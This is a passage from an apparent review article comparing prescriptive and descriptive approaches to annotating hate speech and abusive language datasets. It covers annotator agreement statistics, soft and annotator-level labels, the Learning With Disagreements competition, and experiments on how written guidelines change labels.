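| Identity-directed abuse | Attacks on a group defined by, for example, religion, race, gender or disability |
| Affiliation-directed abuse | Attacks on a group that people join more or less voluntarily, such as a party or profession |
| Person-directed abuse | Attacks on an identifiable person, inside or outside the conversation |
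| Counter speech | Replies that challenge someone else's abuse |
| Non-hateful slurs | Slurs that the writer doesn't use to demean, for example reclaimed ones |
| Neutral | Everything else |

The team recruited 12 annotators through a competitive process and trained them for four weeks, with many one-to-one sessions. Each annotator worked 10 to 20 hours a week for 12 weeks. Two annotators independently labelled every entry, reading each conversation from the beginning. They also highlighted the words that justified each label and noted whether they had needed earlier comments to decide.

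The annotators then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus, using the guidelines and led by a postdoctoral researcher in online abuse. When a discussion exposed an unclear rule, the team revised it. The same expert finally reviewed all the entries in a single pass, because the guidelines and the annotators' experience had changed during the work. Some final labels look wrong at first sight. For example, people who wrote comments with the phrase "orange man bad" were mocking Donald Trump's opponents, though the comments seem to attack Trump.

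Fleiss' kappa was 0.583 overall, ranging from 0.267 for counter speech to 0.754 for non-hateful slurs. Vidgen and colleagues attribute the low figure to the rarity of counter speech and the difficulty of judging whether a reply opposes abuse or quietly supports it. An annotator who missed something early in a thread could also mislabel every later entry that depended on it. For identity-directed abuse, they give a kappa of 0.419 in one place and 0.498 in another. All these scores are for the first, independent labels. The published labels went through discussion and review, and there is no coefficient for how closely a second team would have matched them.

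Researchers still rely on the dataset. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) calls it the only high-quality dataset whose annotators saw whole conversations. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of language models as labellers, uses the dataset's labels as the correct answers.

### Current practice

Few teams have the resources for that much discussion. Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen (2026), in *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations*, labelled 7,388 replies in English and Danish, each paired with the comment it answered. The annotators recorded whether each reply was hateful, whether it was constructive and whether it agreed with the earlier comment. Their definition of hateful covers attempts to degrade, harass or intimidate people over political differences or out of prejudice. It comes with rules for cases likely to cause confusion. For example,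 accusing someone of being hateful does not by itself count as hateful.

Five political science students labelled the English tweets. During the first 200, they worked with the researchers to improve the guidelines and resolve disagreements. After that, at least three students labelled each pair and a majority vote decided the label. Agreement on hatefulness reached an alpha of only 0.46. The team dropped the pairs on which three annotators gave three different answers, which left 5,199 of 5,839 and presumably removed some of the hardest cases. For the main batch of Danish tweets, three students practised on English tweets and then on 150 Danish ones. The team settled disagreements jointly instead of voting, and the leader of the data collection decided any that remained.

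The low alpha is fairly typical, as these projects show:

| Project | Annotators per text | Agreement | How the team settled disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vidgen and colleagues | 2 | κ = 0.58 | Group discussion led by an expert, then expert review |
| Parent and colleagues | 5 | κ = 0.54 | Majority vote |
| Tonneau and colleagues | 3 | κ = 0.50 | Majority vote or discussion, then one researcher's review |
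| Dencker and colleagues, English | 3 or more | α = 0.46 | Majority vote, ties dropped |
| Dencker and colleagues, Danish | 3 | α = 0.58 | Joint discussion, then the team leader |
| Majumdar and colleagues | 2 | κ = 0.81 | A third researcher |

Majumdar and colleagues' agreement score is notably higher than the others, but they labelled the posts themselves, and 1,000 of their 4,000 posts came from verified organisations and were all judged safe. In the other projects, agreement stayed below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667 even with guidelines and training. The consistency of the published labels therefore depends a lot on what the teams did after the first round of labelling, and discussing a label is a better way to check it against the guidelines than a simple majority vote.

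### Trained annotators, pay and support

Prescriptive annotation asks annotators to learn a long document and return to it for hard cases, which is one reason Vidgen and Derczynski prefer trained annotators to crowd workers. Experts or trained workers annotated 28 of the 63 datasets in their review (44%), crowd workers annotated 21 (33%), and a combination of the two annotated seven. Professional moderators annotated three, and the other four consist of invented texts.

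Crowdsourcing is meant to make up for annotators' lack of skill by collecting many labels per post. If 20 untrained people label a post, their individual mistakes may cancel out, but most crowdsourced datasets have only about three labels per post, too few to gain much from this effect. It is also hard to check the work of hundreds of strangers, and fair pay can bring the cost close to that of trained staff. Vidgen and Derczynski want builders to justify crowdsourcing each time they use it. They cite earlier findings that systems trained on expert labels do better, though whether experts label abuse better is disputed. They also admit that "expert" can mean a student with modest training or a scholar of prejudice. Computer scientists may label a subtly abusive post as harmless because they expect software to miss it.

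Annotators also need protection. Some people who moderate abusive content for a living show symptoms similar to post-traumatic stress disorder. Vidgen and Derczynski ask dataset builders to provide emotional and practical support along with appropriate pay. They add that this also benefits the data, because a wider range of people will apply and stay when the work is bearable. The CAD annotators earned well above the living wage and were paid for holidays, meetings and training. They met their supervisors weekly and could use a counselling service, though none did.

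Other teams give less, or at least report less. For *Directed Social Regard* (2026), a study of how online texts treat the people they mention, researchers hired four part-time workers through a staffing agency at $15 an hour for eight weeks. They obtained ethics approval because the texts might harm the annotators' mental health. Dencker and colleagues paid about $18 an hour, the standard rate for student assistants in Denmark. Teams can pay crowd workers fairly too. Röttger and colleagues paid theirs at least £16 an hour, nearly 50% above the London living wage at the time.

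### Objections to a single standard

No guidelines cover every post. Röttger and colleagues concede that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, and that annotators use their own judgement when the rules don't settle a case. Parent and colleagues found that many of their most disputed tweets were replies to conversations the annotators couldn't see. One congratulated a woman on her "great gun control" and steady hand, and the five annotators' answers covered all three options: abuse of a group, other abuse and no abuse. Seeing the rest of the conversation might have helped them, but another rule wouldn't have. Dataset builders can also let annotators mark a post as unclassifiable, as Dencker and colleagues did. Supporters of prescriptive annotation can fairly reply that a standard with gaps is better than none. In an experiment by Röttger and colleagues,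 annotators with detailed guidelines agreed far more than those without.

A harder objection is that someone has to choose whose beliefs go into the guidelines. Röttger and colleagues warn that builders may disregard minority views if they leave marginalised people out of that decision. Wang and colleagues add that researchers' own assumptions shape the definitions even when annotators' opinions play no part, and ask builders to examine and report those assumptions. The choice of definition can change how the same post is labelled. Parent and colleagues count parties and professions as identity groups, so they label an insult to liberals as identity-directed abuse, but it counts as affiliation-directed abuse in CAD. A system trained on Parent and colleagues' dataset to detect identity-directed abuse would therefore flag many posts that a system trained on CAD should leave alone.

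The best reply is that every published label reflects somebody's beliefs. A majority vote among untrained annotators reflects the views of whoever signed up, and nobody has to defend those views. Because both teams wrote down their definitions, later users can see where the definitions differ and choose between them. I think this answers the charge that prescriptive annotation is uniquely biased, but it does little for people whose objections the dataset's builders can ignore.

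Instruction also doesn't remove all personal bias. In an experiment by Sap and colleagues, cited by Röttger and colleagues, targeted prompts only reduced racial bias in annotators' labels. Bhandari argues that precise rules let dataset builders hire annotators who don't share the victims' background. Röttger and colleagues still want a diverse group, and they have the better case, because annotators can't apply a rule against demeaning a group to an insult they don't recognise. Dencker and colleagues had Danish students label English tweets about American politics, and even those with good English may have missed some coded insults. An agreement score won't reveal a blind spot that the whole team shares. Of the 11 CAD annotators who described themselves, eight were white, seven were British and seven were men.

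The work is also slow and expensive. Vidgen and colleagues report hours that put the CAD annotators' total between 1,440 and 2,880, or roughly three to six and a half minutes per entry, without counting the expert's time. At $18 an hour, each entry would cost one to two dollars. Careless labels cause problems too. In an earlier study of prejudice against East Asia, 27% of a classifier's errors turned out to be annotators' mistakes. But the CAD procedure would be hard to apply to a large random sample. At the same pace, Tonneau and colleagues' 540,000 tweets would have taken at least 29,000 hours. They kept their work manageable by reviewing only the tweets that an annotator had flagged as hateful, so any hateful tweet that all three annotators missed stayed labelled as not hateful.

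## The case for keeping every annotator's judgement

Whoever writes a single standard has to decide whose beliefs go into it. Supporters of descriptive annotation prefer to collect many people's beliefs and leave that decision to whoever uses the dataset. They ask annotators questions such as "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and keep every answer. Perspectivists want to preserve the disagreement in models and tests as well. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weak perspectivism, in which researchers consider several perspectives only during annotation, from strong perspectivism, in which the model's output reflects them too.

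### What a majority vote throws away

Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues give the example "I hate boomers". Everyone understands the sentence, but people can reasonably disagree about whether hate speech can target a generation, depending on whether they think age deserves the same protection as religion. Neither side has made a mistake that training could correct, and a written rule would produce agreement only by telling some annotators to answer against their own view.

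If dataset builders keep annotators' conflicting answers, the dataset works like a survey. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of eight countries by Jiang and colleagues, which found that ratings of how harmful sexually explicit language is varied widely between countries, but people in every country rated support for mass murder as very harmful. A platform could use such results to see where one global rule would be uncontroversial and where it would impose one country's standards on another.

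A majority vote hides disagreement among annotators. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and three native speakers of each dialect labelled the comments in that dialect as sexist or not. All three annotators called 24.3% of the comments sexist, and only two of the three called another 18.1% sexist. So more than four in ten of the comments with a "sexist" majority label had an annotator who disagreed.

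Carelessness explains little of the disagreement. The nine annotators correctly labelled an average of 98.3% of the hidden comments that had a clear answer, and when they saw 96 comments a second time, they repeated their first label 93.4% of the time. Yet one Moroccan annotator called 33% of the comments sexist and another 55%. They had the same definition and examples, so they probably differed in how bad a comment had to be to count as sexist.

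Majority voting is most worrying when the people an insult targets are a minority of the annotators, because they may recognise something the others miss and be outvoted every time. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) cites work by Fleisig and colleagues, who found that modelling the targeted group's own ratings recovers information lost in the merged labels.

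Moderators still have to remove a post or leave it up, even when annotators disagree. One perspectivist answer is jury learning, a method by Gordon and colleagues. Their model predicts how each annotator would label a new post, and the platform chooses a panel of annotators whose predicted votes decide. For example, the platform can give women half the seats when the post is about women. Someone still chooses whose views count, but the choice is visible and easy to change without relabelling anything.

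### One post, five annotators

Suppose five people label "I hate boomers". Ana and Chloe call it hateful, and Ben, Dev and Ema don't. Builders can turn these answers into a training target in three ways:

| Training target | Value for this post | What the model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Not hateful | One probability, as close to 0 as possible |
| Soft label | 40% hateful | One probability, close to 0.4 |
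| Annotator-level labels | Ana and Chloe yes; Ben, Dev and Ema no | Five probabilities, one for each person |

Most classifiers learn by reducing a penalty called cross-entropy:

loss = −s × ln(p) − (1 − s) × ln(1 − p)

Here p is the model's probability that the post is hateful and s is the target. With the majority label, s is 0 and the loss keeps falling as p approaches 0, so training pushes the model towards certainty. With the soft label, s is 0.4 and the loss is lowest, at about 0.67, when p is also 0.4, and it rises to about 1.85 if p is 0.01. Training on soft labels therefore penalises the model for being sure about a post that divided the annotators.

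Models trained on annotator-level labels usually have one shared part, which turns the text into numbers, and a small output layer for each annotator. When Ana labels a post, her label adjusts the shared part and her own layer, but not Ben's. The model therefore learns about language from everyone's labels, but learns Ana's threshold for calling a post abusive only from hers. This design becomes impractical when thousands of annotators have each labelled only a few posts. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, describes models that instead store a short list of numbers for each annotator and combine it with the text.

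Researchers can score a predicted soft label with the Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between the real and predicted shares for every label. With two labels it simplifies to:

MD = |s − ŝ| + |(1 − s) − (1 − ŝ)| = 2 × |s − ŝ|

The score is 2|s − ŝ|, where s is the real share of "hateful" votes and ŝ is the predicted share, so it ranges from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). The real share for the boomer post is 40%, so a model that predicts 30% scores 0.2. A model that answers "not hateful" with certainty scores 0.8, although a test against the majority label would count its answer as correct.

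When a model predicts each annotator's label separately, researchers use the error rate, the share of annotators whose label the model got wrong. Suppose a model predicts that Ben and Dev will call the post hateful and the others won't, and it is wrong about four of the five annotators. Its Manhattan distance is still 0 because it has the right number of votes, and a soft label records only how many people objected, not who they were.

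### The Learning With Disagreements competition

Learning With Disagreements is a series of competitions in which research teams build systems for the same data. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report on the third edition. Fifteen teams submitted predictions. In one task they predicted the soft label of each text, and in the other they predicted what each annotator had answered. The organisers used four datasets:

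| Dataset | Question for annotators | Texts | Annotators per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | How sarcastic is this reply, from 1 to 6? | 7,036 | 4 to 6 |
| MultiPICo, in nine languages | Is this reply ironic? | 18,778 | About 5 |
| Paraphrase detection | How close in meaning are two questions, from −5 to 5? | 500 | 4 |
| VariErr NLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 500 | 4 |

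None of them is about abuse, though the 2023 edition covered hate speech, misogyny and offensive language. For the two rating scales, the organisers replaced the Manhattan distance with measures that penalise near misses less than distant ones.

The team Opt-ICL came first in both tasks. It trained a language model on more than 40 other datasets with recorded disagreement, then on each competition dataset. To predict one person's answer, it gave the model as many of that person's earlier answers as would fit. These examples greatly improved its results, whereas adding the person's age, gender and other details made almost no difference. The three best teams all produced their soft labels by predicting each person's answer and adding up the predictions.

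On the irony data, the gains over a trivial method were much smaller for predicting individuals' answers than for predicting a group's distribution of answers. Opt-ICL had a Manhattan distance of 0.422, compared with 0.518 for a baseline that always gave the most common distribution. It mispredicted 28.9% of individual answers, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always gave the most common answer, and no other team did significantly better than that baseline. On the other three datasets, Opt-ICL's gains were about as large for individuals as for groups. Some teams did far better on the two small datasets, but they could use the annotators' written explanations of their answers, which a moderation system wouldn't have. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well the systems would predict the answers of new annotators.

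### Do these models protect minority views?

The results for abusive language are mixed. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained two Arabic language models on all three kinds of target. Soft and annotator-level labels brought the predicted vote shares somewhat closer to the real ones, while accuracy against the majority label stayed about the same. Soft labels improved predictions for comments that had divided the annotators but worsened them for unanimous comments. None of the models could reliably predict which comments would divide annotators.

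In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) used 40 datasets, 13 of them on hate speech. They sorted annotators into a few groups based on how often each pair agreed, then trained on each group's labels. This avoids training a separate model for an annotator who labelled only a few hundred posts. On hate speech, the best version averaged an F1 of 73.9, compared with 61.2 for training on majority labels. Part of that gap may come from failed training runs. On the isiZulu data, the majority-label model scored 21.0 and the grouped one 89.7, a difference that disagreement alone is unlikely to explain. The team also scored every model against the majority label, so the results show that minority answers can help predict the majority label, but not that the models preserve minority answers.

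A more direct test is whether models predict dissenters as well as everyone else. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets and found that the more often an annotator disagreed with the others, the worse the predictions for that annotator were. For each standard deviation of extra disagreement, the squared error rose by 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of labels a person had contributed made no significant difference. Some frequent dissenters may just be careless, and nobody can predict random answers. But the pattern is a problem for perspectivists, because their models predict worst the people whose views they most want to keep. Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that builders who care most about model performance should work on their guidelines.

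### The reanalysis of HateXplain

Three crowdworkers labelled each of the 20,148 posts in the HateXplain dataset as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza and colleagues examined the individual labels and found that the workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, workers disagreed on 950 posts, and on 405 of these (42.6%) they disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or offensive. The paper's abstract gives 42.6% as a share of all disagreement in HateXplain, but the figure covers only the test posts.

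Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that disagreement concentrates where offence turns into hate. But on each of the other 545 disputed posts, which were the majority, at least one worker called the post normal and another didn't, so they disagreed about whether it was abusive at all.

They also trained three versions of BERT, a widely used language model, and tested them against the majority label:

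| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Annotator-level labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong on the hate/offence boundary | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

Keeping the disagreement didn't make the models more accurate on disputed posts, but it did make them less confident when they were wrong, which is useful for a platform that sends uncertain cases to human moderators. The low accuracy is weaker evidence against perspectivism than it looks, because when two workers out of three decide a label, a different three might have decided otherwise, and a model can't predict which three saw a post. For the third version, the researchers also averaged the predictions for 106 annotators into one answer. They acknowledge that this can remove minority views the model had learned.

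Workers highlighted the words that justified their labels, which makes it possible to check whether the disputes came from misreading. On boundary posts, the highlighting of pairs who chose different labels overlapped about as much as that of pairs who chose the same label (0.586 and 0.568, where 1 means identical words). This suggests that workers who disagreed had read the same evidence and judged it differently. It doesn't rule out haste, since a worker who skims a post will probably highlight the slur too.

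They propose changing the annotation itself, for example by replacing the categories with a harm scale from 1 to 5, which they expect to reduce disagreement at the boundary. But Xu and Jurgens cite a finding that people vary more on fine-grained ratings than on yes-or-no labels.

### Five people are a very small survey

If a dataset is a survey, it has to meet the standards of one. Suppose 40% of a platform's users would call "I hate boomers" hateful and a dataset builder picks five of them at random. The chance that exactly two of the five will call it hateful is about 35%, so the soft label will be wrong roughly two times out of three. There is also a 32% chance that three or more will call it hateful, which would reverse the majority label. A margin of error of ten percentage points would take about 92 annotators per post, or 920,000 labels for 10,000 posts. Even then, the sample would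 represent only the people the builder drew from, and crowdworkers differ from the public in ways that affect their labels.

Röttger and colleagues say that a representative picture needs dozens or hundreds of annotators per text. They cite a study in which Sap and colleagues asked 641 people about toxicity but could afford only 15 texts. The usual three to five annotators can show that a post is contested, but not what share of the public would object. Perspectivists can fairly reply that majority labels come from the same few people and hide the uncertainty too. Models trained on many posts can also partly make up for having few judgements on each one.

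### Error, ambiguity and belief

In descriptive annotation, a slip looks just like a minority view. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, tried to find out how often each happens. They took 2,574 English tweets on which five crowdworkers had disagreed about offensiveness, and a trained linguist assigned each tweet a main cause:

| Cause | Tweets | Example |
|---|---|---|
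| Subjectivity, such as political beliefs or tolerance of swearing | 1,699 (66%) | "2nd wave about to be a bitch" |
| Ambiguity, such as sarcasm, metaphor or reported speech | 503 (20%) | "Who knew a side effect of COVID would be gross incompetence." |
| Missing information, such as an absent thread or link | 360 (14%) | "Wtaf, a farce in three parts:" |
| Sloppy annotation | 12 (0.5%) | A harmless line about art that someone had called offensive |

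About 40% of the tweets had more than one cause of disagreement. The results support the perspectivists, but the linguist worked from the tweets and never asked the crowdworkers why they chose their labels. A tweet about a divisive topic counted as a likely case of personal bias, so a careless label on a tweet about Trump could easily be classified as subjectivity. The original dataset had also gone through strict quality control, which probably removed most of the sloppy work. A second linguist classified 200 of the tweets and reached a kappa of 0.59 with the first, so the two did not always agree on the causes.

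Asking annotators to reconsider their answers gives better evidence of whether a disagreement is real or a mistake. For VariErr, one of the competition datasets, four people labelled 500 sentence pairs and wrote a short explanation for each label. In a second round, all four judged whether each explanation justified its label, which produced 7,732 judgements. With the boomer post, Ben might explain that "it's about an age group, and age isn't protected", and stand by that in the second round. Ana might accept his explanation as reasonable even though she disagrees. Dev might explain that "the writer is only joking about boxers", then reject that explanation himself on a second look. Ben's label would then be a real difference of opinion, and Dev's would be a slip. The method takes a lot of work, because each label needs an explanation and four further judgements.

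*ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, reports another complication, found by sorting annotators' disagreements by hand. In some cases both answers were correct, and in others the disagreement followed automatically from an earlier one about the same comment. The sorting took so much work that it covered only part of the data.

Showing annotators some posts again later in the job is a cheaper way to detect noise. If someone answers differently the second time, at least some of their disagreement with others is noise. Bazaid and Zubiaga's annotators changed their minds on about 7% of repeated comments, but Xu and Jurgens cite a study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which people contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. At the 25% rate, a dataset builder who treated every lone dissent as a perspective would keep many accidental labels.

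### Is hate a matter of opinion?

*Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026), a paper on moderation, takes the descriptive approach, treating every annotation of hate speech as a valid expression of the annotator's perspective. Some critics think this approach misunderstands what hate speech is. In *Subjective Isms?* (2024), Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat object that it gives equal standing to every position on racism or sexism, including the position that a racist remark isn't racist.

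Their argument depends on a distinction between hate and offence. Racism, sexism and other "isms" rely on stereotypes, which do harm because many people share them. Researchers can list the stereotypes that circulate in a society at a given time, just as they can list its customs. Whether a sentence draws on one is therefore a fact about the society that doesn't depend on one reader's feelings. Offence does depend on the reader. A man may find "women need to be protected" charming and a woman may find it insulting, but the sentence contains the same stereotype in both cases.

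Cercas Curry and colleagues argue that many apparent differences of opinion are differences in annotators' ability or willingness to see a stereotype. They cite a study by Larimore and colleagues in which white annotators were much worse than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. They add that people avoid calling a statement sexist when they agree with it, because that would make them sexist too. A majority vote doesn't fix this, since the majority may be the people who can't see the problem. Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend that dataset builders recruit annotators with relevant experience, involve experts throughout, and let annotators say when they lack the experience to judge a post.

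The objection is stronger against the view that every answer is valid than against descriptive annotation itself. A pollster who records racist opinions doesn't endorse them, and Cercas Curry and colleagues would need a record of who missed the racism in a post to test their claim about ability. But the objection counts against training a moderation system on the average of all the answers, because the people who missed the racism would help set the threshold.

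Perspectivists can reply that societies don't agree on their norms either. Cercas Curry and colleagues concede that norms are fuzzy at the edges, that it may be impossible to find a competent judge for every post, and that belonging to the targeted group doesn't always make someone competent. Wang and colleagues argue that any definition of hate speech is what the sociologist Max Weber called an ideal type, a deliberate simplification that no real case fits completely. They point out that Meta and X have both changed their policies on transphobic hate speech. Anyone who labels posts by a society's norms must still choose which part of the society and which year to use.

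Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues try to limit the dispute by distinguishing ambiguous posts from polyphonic ones. A post is ambiguous if readers lack the information to interpret it. "I will take this bitch out", for example, may refer to a woman or a dog. A post is polyphonic if readers understand it and several judgements are still valid, as with the boomers. An open call to exclude a group from society is neither, so a model should label it hate speech. The team thus accepts the critics' point that some hate isn't a matter of opinion, while leaving room for disagreement elsewhere. The distinction also suggests different remedies, since context can resolve an ambiguous post but not a polyphonic one. Researchers have barely begun to use it, and in a review of 64 papers the team found none that explicitly tested whether a model could tell the two apart. Someone also has to decide which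 posts are polyphonic, and people who disagree about a post may well disagree about that too.

Dataset builders can do much of what the critics want by asking annotators better questions. The guidelines for *ParsHate* (2026), a dataset of Persian tweets, separate hate speech from merely offensive language, as the Davidson corpus did. This helps with clear cases, but HateXplain made the same distinction, and its workers still split between the two labels on 405 test posts. They could choose only one label, though many posts are both. Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend labelling hate and offence separately and asking whether a post refers to a stereotype about a group. Two workers who split between "hate speech" and "offensive" might then agree that a post uses a stereotype and differ only on how much it offended them. Builders could hold the answers about stereotypes to a written standard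 and keep every answer about offence.

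## How far written guidelines change the labels

Supporters of prescriptive annotation think that sufficiently detailed written instructions can lead different people to the same labels. Perspectivists expect much of the disagreement to remain because it comes from what people believe. Several teams have tested this by giving the same texts to different groups of people under different instructions. Some found no gain in agreement, and one found a very large gain. Most found that instructions change how many texts people call abusive, whether or not agreement rises.

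### Adding a short definition

Ross and colleagues, who had reached an alpha of only 0.38 among themselves, showed 20 German tweets to 56 internet users. Participants said whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it, and how offensive it was on a scale from 1 to 6. Twenty-five randomly chosen participants saw Twitter's rule on hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet. The other 31 saw no definition.

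| | With Twitter's definition | Without a definition | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% | 0.26 |
| Should be banned | 32.6% | 17.6% | 0.01 |
| Average offensiveness | 3.49 | 3.42 | 0.55 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the definition had no effect. Only the difference in bans is statistically significant.

Giving people a definition of hate speech did not consistently improve agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across both groups and all three questions. The definition did strengthen the link between calling a tweet hate speech and thinking it should be removed. People without a definition would have left online more than half of the tweets they called hate speech, while people with one gave different answers to the two questions only 18 times in 500.

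Ross and colleagues take this to mean that participants partly aligned their own opinions with the definition. A simpler explanation is that Twitter's definition was a rule beginning "You may not", so anyone who decided that a tweet fitted the definition had already decided that it broke Twitter's rules.

The rule also left it unclear how to label these tweets. It prohibited direct attacks on people because of their race, national origin, religion and several other characteristics, but refugee status was not on the list. A participant reading a sentence like "the refugees will live off our money" still had to decide whether the rule covered refugees and whether a generalisation was an attack.

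The two groups did agree on which tweets were worse. The share of people who called a tweet hate speech in one group correlated at 0.895 with the share in the other. Averages over 25 or 31 people can correlate this strongly even when individuals disagree, because people may rank the tweets in roughly the same order but differ on how bad a tweet must be to count as hate speech.

### Adding detailed guidelines

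Ross and colleagues concluded that annotators need much more detailed instructions. Röttger and colleagues later compared detailed instructions with short ones. They randomly divided 60 UK crowdworkers into three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. All 60 labelled the same 200 tweets from the Davidson corpus as hateful or not, in the same order. The team chose only tweets on which the original three workers had split two to one, half of them labelled hateful and half not, to get material that people would disagree about.

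| Group | What annotators read | Pairs that agreed | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Control | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and a one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Prescriptive | The same question as the control group, with a link to detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

On average, close to 27% of pairs of annotators disagreed about a post in the descriptive and control groups, compared with 6% in the prescriptive group. When 20 people label a post, 27% disagreement corresponds to about three dissenters, and 6% to less than one.

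Kappa jumped because people in the prescriptive group labelled more alike, not because the mix of labels changed. The scores imply chance agreement of 67% in the descriptive group, 68% in the control group and 71% in the prescriptive group, so the rarer label was about equally rare in all three.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the guidelines, because the researchers also asked the prescriptive group, but not the control group, to give "objective judgments" and disregard their own feelings about each post. Some of the gain may come from that request, though it alone seems unlikely to have taught 20 strangers to apply the same standard.

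The results of Ross and colleagues and Röttger and colleagues are compatible once a two-sentence definition is distinguished from a detailed set of guidelines. Both teams found that a short definition did not improve agreement. Röttger and colleagues' control group, which had only a short definition, disagreed about much the same posts as the descriptive group, which suggests that people with a short definition rely on their own views. The definition required a post to be abusive and aimed at a protected group "(e.g., women)", which leaves unclear whether a demeaning word for women, used against one person, is an attack on women. The labels of many tweets in the Davidson corpus depend on that sort of question.

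### Why real projects score lower

A kappa of 0.78 is well above the 0.58 of Vidgen and colleagues and the 0.50 of Tonneau and colleagues, whose annotators also worked from written guidelines. Both teams used more than two categories, which gives annotators more ways to differ. The type of text probably matters too, because nearly every tweet in the Davidson corpus contains a listed slur or swear word, and one ruling about a word can decide the labels of dozens of tweets. Annotators can't apply such a ruling to abuse that contains no telltale word.

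Raw agreement percentages can hide the effect of guidelines. *HateDay* told annotators to follow extensive guidelines strictly and had each of them practise on 100 posts. All three annotators then agreed on 93.4% of the random tweets. That is about 95.5% agreement between pairs of annotators, slightly more than in Röttger and colleagues' prescriptive group. But almost all random tweets are harmless, so most of that agreement reveals little about how consistently the annotators labelled the few hateful ones.

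Instructions also work better for some categories than others. In Tonneau and colleagues' study, average agreement was 0.71 for adult content but only 0.25 for scams. When annotators separated violent from non-violent hateful tweets, the average kappa was 0.67, ranging from 0.45 to 0.79 across languages. Khurana and colleagues think a clear definition can confine disagreement to borderline cases, and they note that even courts struggle to interpret hate speech law consistently.

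### What the definition covers

*Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (Wessel, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of a definition's length and meaning separately, on the related task of rating media bias. In the study, 354 Americans rated news articles for linguistic, gender, political and context bias. For each kind of bias, the researchers wrote three definitions based on different concepts in the literature, each in a short and a long version, for 24 in all. Each participant used one definition per kind and rated six of the 300 articles on a scale from 1 to 6.

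The three definitions of linguistic bias were biased word choice, grammar that hides who did something, and demeaning labels. Given the invented headline "Protester dies in clash with police", an annotator looking for hidden agency might call it biased because it leaves out who killed the protester, while an annotator looking for demeaning labels would find none. Across all the articles, people rated linguistic bias at 3.77 under the word-choice definition, 3.40 under the hidden-agency definition and 2.97 under the demeaning-labels definition. The other effects were smaller but statistically significant, and participants' political views explained almost none of the variation.

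Length made hardly any difference. The long definitions shifted ratings only for linguistic bias, from 3.24 to 3.50, and they raised alpha among people who shared a definition only from 0.35 to 0.40. Röttger and colleagues found that detail matters, but the two teams added different kinds of detail. Wessel and colleagues deliberately left edge cases and negative examples out of their long definitions, which only explained the same concept at greater length, whereas detailed guidelines for hate speech include decisions on doubtful cases. The most likely explanation of both results is that annotators agree more when someone has decided the hard cases for them, and that extra explanation does little. No experiment has yet tested this directly.

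The effect of the definition was also small compared with the differences between people. It accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings of linguistic bias, 1% for gender bias and less than half a percent for political and context bias. Among people using the same definition, alpha was 0.39 overall and 0.11 for gender bias. The wording of the question may have contributed to this disagreement, since participants rated whether an article was biased "in my opinion". A definition can therefore change the average rating while individuals still disagree widely, much as Twitter's rule did in the study by Ross and colleagues. Ratings changed most for articles in the middle of the scale, except for context bias.

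In *Explain the Flag* (2026), people relabeled texts from existing English, French and Greek datasets under a new definition of hate speech. The new labels generally agreed poorly with the old ones. The English and French datasets seemed to use a narrower definition, while the Greek one, which covered offensive language, had flagged more tweets.

### Splitting the judgement into smaller questions

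Dataset builders can also avoid asking whether a post is hate speech. Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues (2020), in *Annotating for Hate Speech*, argue that people place the threshold for that label in different places, so annotators should answer narrower questions and leave the label to the researchers. They developed their questions for MaNeCo, a corpus of more than 2.5 million comments from the website of the *Times of Malta*. Annotators say:

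1. whether the comment's attitude is positive, negative or neutral;
2. if it is negative, whether it targets an individual or a group, which group, and whether an individual is attacked for belonging to one;
3. how the comment expresses the attitude, for example through an insult, a stereotype, sarcasm, a suggestion or a threat, and whether any suggestion calls for violence.

A negative comment that targets a minority and contains a suggestion or a threat counts as hate speech. If the comments referred to migrants, "They should all go home" would qualify, whereas "They are lazy" would count as a milder form of discrimination. Researchers who want a broader definition can include the milder forms without relabelling anything.

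In a pilot, 24 people, mostly academics and students, labelled 15 comments from an earlier Maltese corpus. Twelve used the definition in Malta's criminal code and answered yes or no. The other twelve answered several smaller questions, and the researchers derived a yes or no from their answers. Pairwise agreement was 76.8% in the first group and 84.6% in the second. Assimakopoulos and colleagues report that Fleiss' kappa was 0.54 in the first group and 0.69 in the second, and that Randolph's kappa, which assumes annotators guess each label equally often, was 0.48 and 0.58.

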